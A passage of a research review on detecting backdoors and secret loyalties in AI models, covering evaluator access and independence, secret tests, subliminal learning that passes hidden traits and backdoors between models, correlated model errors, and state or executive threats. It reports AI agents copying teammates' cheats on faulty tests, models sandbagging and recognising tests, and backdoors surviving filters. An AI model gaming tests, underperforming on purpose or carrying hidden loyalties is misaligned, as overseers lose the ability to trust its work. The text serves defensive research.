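In the seven-party example, catching 36 of 41 backdoors would reduce the total risk from 6.8% to about 0.9%. Catching 22%, as the agent did on the hardest AuditBench models, would reduce it only to 5.3%. But most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoors were of a well-known kind with a fixed trigger. They warn that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore anything except the exact phrase. They also had to write a separate final test for each of the two behaviours, so an evaluator would need some idea of what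 kinds of harm to look for.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a much wider range of prompts and see where the activations differ most. The clean model has learned to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but has never seen the trigger for any hidden behaviour, so a large difference may reveal one.

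Prompts close to the trigger also tend to stand out, which gives the evaluator a clue. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and even calmer prompts on the subject produced larger differences than usual. Across eight backdoored models, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for ranking relevant prompts near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01 to 0.02.

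An attacker who knew the method could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor. However, the researchers had added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An evaluator without prompts close to the trigger would probably learn less. The method also needs a comparison model that really is clean.

Catching a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Such a probe could monitor a released model, but during testing it helps only if someone happens to use the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features can distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the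 trigger from the start. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to use a model's internals to work out triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. The attempt succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What different kinds of access add

The table lists results from several of these experiments. The percentages are not directly comparable because the experiments used different hidden behaviours and measures of success.

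| What the evaluator has | Example of what it achieved | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Found 35.5% of the AuditBench behaviours | Narrow loyalties, and backdoors that need a secret key |
| Answers and the name of the beneficiary | Exposed a narrow loyalty in up to 17% of attempts | Loyalties to anyone it does not suspect |
| Weights | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed trigger | Triggers that depend on context, and cryptographic backdoors |
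| Weights and permission to train | Restored the full ability of every sandbagging model | Which models had been sandbagging |
| Training data | Five of the seven most suspicious examples were poisoned | Harmless-looking poison, and changes made directly to the weights |

An evaluator should have as many kinds of access as possible, because each helps against different attackers. Reading the training data can expose a dishonest vendor but not a compute provider that edits the weights. The kinds also work better together. For example, if the data contains several odd conversations about one politician, the evaluator can test the model for loyalty to that politician.

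### What keeps an evaluator independent

A developer usually decides whether to let an outside evaluator in, and on what terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When developers share more, they usually negotiate a private contract, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. The developer's control may not matter much if the suspect is a data vendor, since the developer wants to catch it too, but it matters a great deal if the suspect is one of the developer's own executives.

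Payment is another problem, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be less thorough. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and suggest standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient evaluator. They also recommend a waiting period before people move between evaluators and AI companies in either direction, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Insurers, customers or a fund that every developer contributes to could pay instead. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit from more auditing, but these precautions are ordinary in other industries.

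The evaluator should also choose which copy of the model it tests, since a dishonest integrator could offer it one from before someone added the backdoor. Access to the development records would let the evaluator make that choice. Brundage and colleagues also think an audit's findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

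- **AAL-1** is the best that anyone does today. The evaluator relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines a particular system. They recommend this as a minimum for all developers of leading models.
- **AAL-2** involves more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
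- **AAL-3** goes further in checking the company's claims and practices, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the evaluator rule out any serious deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either.

Current audits therefore can't reliably ensure that a dishonest developer would need the evaluator's help to hide a backdoor. At AAL-1, the developer may be able to mislead an honest evaluator. Even at AAL-4, an evaluator that had verified all the developer's records could still miss a backdoor if nobody knew how to detect it, and better access would not overcome the cryptographic limits on detection.

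A government evaluator does not depend on the developer for money, but it may still need the developer's permission to test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models, yet Kelly reported that it had no part in testing Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute says that the most promising methods from its sandbagging exercise need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. A government evaluator also might not report a backdoor that another part of its government had planted, and Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. Foreign customers would have particular reason to want a second evaluator from another country.

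### Whether to keep the tests secret

An attacker who has a copy of the evaluator's tests can keep adjusting a backdoor until it passes. If the tests catch 80% of backdoors and the attacker privately tries ten versions, each with an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass. Forethought's research note therefore suggests that companies might keep some details of their audits from most of their own staff. It also suggests letting the defenders choose their methods after the attackers have finished, and giving them more computing power. Some recent models also show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, so familiar tests might fail even if no attacker has seen them.

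But secret tests are harder for others to check. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published detection methods on their own backdoored models and found that both caught fewer of these models than the methods' inventors had claimed. One detected nothing unless the evaluator already knew the hidden behaviour. If the inventors had kept these methods secret, customers might still be relying on them. Secrecy also makes it easier for a corrupt or careless evaluator to run weak tests unnoticed, and harder for an honest developer to challenge a false alarm.

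A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to publish its methods but not details such as the exact prompts, the list of suspected beneficiaries and the random choices. Haselhorst and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew how their method worked but not which prompts the evaluator would use for training, and their method still worked. The evaluator could publish old prompts once it had replaced them.

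A regulator could also measure how well an evaluator's secret tests work, without seeing them, by sending the evaluator an unlabelled mix of clean models and models with known backdoors. The evaluator would have to catch 149 out of 149 backdoors to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 98% of such backdoors. This would be expensive with large models, and the result would apply only to the kinds of backdoor the regulator included. The trials also would not expose a corrupt evaluator that did well in them but later did not report one real backdoor.

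## Shared models, owners and managers: when separate parties fail together

Dividing a pipeline among eight organisations helps only if trouble at one leaves the others unaffected. In a common-cause failure, one event or actor compromises several supposedly separate parties at once. For example, a data vendor and an evaluator might both rely on the same backdoored AI model or answer to the same government. Common causes limit how much any division of the work can help, because an attacker who can compromise every party can meet any collusion threshold.

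### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and chooses an output by vote. The method is as reliable as promised only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

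Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that others had already tested heavily.

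Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities did not help, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both. In one case, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear, but some parts of the problem were harder than others. Even the student with the most professional experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

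The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements. Knight and Leveson had concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

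Engineers cannot easily prove that a particular set of programs is independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish this when failures have to be extremely rare. Similarly, no practical test could show an AI developer that two of its suppliers will never be compromised together. Knight and Leveson pointed to hardware engineers, who look for causes that could affect several parts at once and change the design to remove them. For an AI pipeline, this would mean listing the models, software, owners and managers its parties share.

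Independent versions are also expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) says that N versions cost about N times as much as one, but that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method. But if one AI model writes all the versions, they could share its mistakes and any backdoor it has.

### One model used by several parties

Letting one AI model both write and review changes is dangerous across companies as well as within one. A vendor might use a model to write training examples, while the developer uses the same model to filter them, the fine-tuner uses it to grade answers and the evaluator uses it to look for backdoors. Someone who had secretly tampered with that model could influence all four steps without recruiting anyone.

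Filtering may not stop a model from passing on a hidden trait, because the data can look completely unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe and repeat the original experiment:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal, such as owls.
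2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names the teacher's favourite more often than before.

The effect also appeared with chess moves and with preferences for particular people. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, one student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. A simple classifier could hardly distinguish the numbers from a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. The effect varied widely between traits, and one of the three models tested showed almost none.

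A backdoor can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. The researchers also gave the student the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which is more information than a vendor's customer would normally get. The backdoor also transferred when they used the sequences as ordinary text, without the probabilities, but that experiment used 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

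### When subliminal learning fails

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed through lists of numbers between models with the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Researchers still disagree about why. One proposed explanation is that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers. A different base model would link words and numbers differently, so training it on the same lists would have a different effect.

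Researchers also disagreed about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, a student named the wolf in up to 50% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only about 13% when given none. The untrained model did so in 9%.

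*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) partly overturned this result. With about 26,000 lists of numbers, a student with all its weights trained named the cat in 3% of answers, compared with 87% for one trained with the smallest set of added weights. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. A dataset that seems harmless in a small trial might therefore have a different effect in the real training run.

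Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between different base models. The poisoned answers in the Phantom Transfer experiments did work across model families, but follow-up work cited by Feng and colleagues found subtle traces of the preference in them, which people and AI judges could often spot. Using a different base model may therefore force an attacker to leave evidence that a reviewer could find.

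### Using different model families

The obvious remedy is for each party to use a model from a different developer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and have the models check each other's work. A developer that records which model wrote each piece of AI-generated data could also avoid training a model on text from a closely related model, or at least examine that text more carefully.

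As the earlier comparison of 15 open models suggested, however, different brands are not fully independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

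effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

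*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so the correlation may increase as models improve.

These figures are for unintended errors. There is no reason to expect a backdoor planted in one company's model to appear in another's, so using models from different families could work better against sabotage than against error. But a buyer may not know which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* mentions a Google model and one from the company Writer whose answers matched on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

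Using several families also means accepting some weaker models. On another of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right 84% of the time and the full panel only 78%. Keeping records of which model wrote what is easier, but the developer must trust its vendors to report this honestly.

### AI agents that copy each other's cheating

Developers increasingly give AI agents separate jobs, such as writing code, reviewing it and checking the logs. Agents can influence each other even if nobody has tampered with them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

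Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Its instructions were to report faulty tests and never to write code just to pass them. In most experiments, the agent could also read a record of its teammates' submissions. The table shows how often agents cheated in several of the experiments that used the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
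|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating could also start without one. When teams learned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

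The choice of model mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that this result may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

None of this shows that a backdoor can spread from one agent to another. The agents cheated openly, and the models' weights never changed. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. A backdoor, by contrast, would remain in the weights after such a handover. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats could have a lasting effect if they ended up in a later model's training data.

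The study suggests that agents with different jobs are not truly separate if they read each other's work. If one backdoored agent got a bad change accepted, honest agents might make similar changes. However, the AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the agents it was reviewing. That is encouraging for violations a reviewer can see, but a backdoor's author would try to make the change look harmless.

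Developers could give each agent a fresh start and show it only what its job requires, though agents would then lose some of the benefit of building on each other's work. Vaid also recommends running hidden tests and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before marking any work as accepted. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them spreading.

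### One government or one intruder

A government may be able to give the same secret order to several companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require communications companies to build surveillance capabilities, and forbids those companies from disclosing the order without permission. Neither law appears to have been tested on an order to backdoor an AI model. An informal threat to withdraw contracts or licences might also work.

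One remedy is to put essential parties in different countries. If a US company trains a model and a Swiss company must approve its release, neither government can lawfully order both to cooperate. There seems to be no direct evidence on how well this works for AI. Allied governments might help each other, and a foreign partner's own government could put pressure on it.

This remedy conflicts with the kind of vetting used for trusted foundries, which helps against foreign spies but not against the US government. Export controls and secrecy rules may also prevent a foreign company from receiving the weights or data it would need to check.

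Intruders can reach several companies too, especially through shared suppliers. In 2020, investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. The White House said in February 2021 that about 18,000 organisations had downloaded the update, and that the hackers had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Similarly, if a vendor, a fine-tuner and an evaluator all use the same login service, one flaw in it could expose all three.

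One intruder can also act as both an insider and a public web source. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese spies do this without any insider's help. They steal login details from engineers at an AI company, study its data filters, and then post poisoned code online that they know will pass them.

Separate login services, cloud providers and security teams would make a joint break-in harder. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that a leading state's standard operation might involve about 100 people and up to $10 million, while a top-priority one could involve 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. Even states have a limited supply of software flaws that defenders haven't found, and may not want to waste them. Some attacks would be deterred if each company required a different flaw, but a top-priority operation might still succeed against all of them. The defenders would also have to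 pay to secure several systems, and small companies may secure theirs less well than one large provider would.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to set up a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies share warnings about attacks. If one company discovered an intruder, the others could then look for the same one. They say the government would need to protect companies from antitrust claims over sharing this information.

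### Owners and executives who can overrule everyone

Separate companies can also come under one owner, as Cursor and SpaceX did. A developer that relies on two suppliers being independent should require them to disclose changes of ownership, and should review the arrangement whenever one is sold.

The same problem exists inside a company. Two-person approval guards against a rogue engineer, but both approvers may report to the same executive. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They think the temptation would be greatest if a company suddenly gained a much more powerful model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also names company executives among the people a model might secretly serve.

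Banerjee and Aarne do not propose a remedy specifically for executives. One way to restrain even a chief executive, as Anthropic has recommended, would be to split the key that signs each release into five shares, any three of which are enough to sign. If the company held only two, its executives could not release a model without an outsider's agreement. Customers' systems would have to reject unsigned models, because otherwise an executive could order engineers to remove the signing requirement.

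Giving outsiders shares of the key that signs releases would slow down urgent repairs, and they could block a release for selfish reasons or lose their shares. They would also need enough information to judge what they were signing, or they might approve whatever the company sent them. An easier first step would be to choose approvers who report to different managers and let them take concerns directly to the board, although a chief executive who controlled the board could still overrule them.

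Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, among other scandals, as a warning about powerful people who face too little scrutiny. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. It worked much like a backdoor, with the test conditions as its trigger. Outside researchers helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions on real roads. This supports having evaluators who do not answer to a company's managers and test under realistic conditions.

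### Whether the risk of exposure deters conspirators

Separation arguably does not have to be perfect, because every extra person in a conspiracy might confess, make a mistake or report the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each accomplice has an independent 5% chance per year of exposing the plot. The chance that the secret lasts five years is then 77% with one accomplice and 36% with four, so an attacker might give up on a plan that needs several helpers.

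The consequences can be serious, from sanctions against a state to prison for an employee. A secret loyalty also gives investigators a suspect, because it has to benefit somebody.

However, the Volkswagen fraud lasted about six years despite the risk of large penalties, and the company later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims. People may also keep a secret because they fear losing their jobs, or because each knows only a small part of the plan.

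When a single cause compromises several parties, it can also reduce the chance that an accomplice will talk. If one backdoored model writes the data, filters it and audits the result, the companies that use it may not know about the backdoor. An intruder who breaks into three companies does not need anyone's cooperation. A government order can keep employees silent, because they might be prosecuted for revealing it. An executive who wants to implant a backdoor still needs helpers, but could need fewer as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

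The risk of exposure is therefore most likely to deter an attacker who has to persuade people at separate companies to break the law. Developers can strengthen this deterrent by protecting employees who report wrongdoing and keeping records that would let investigators trace a backdoor years later.
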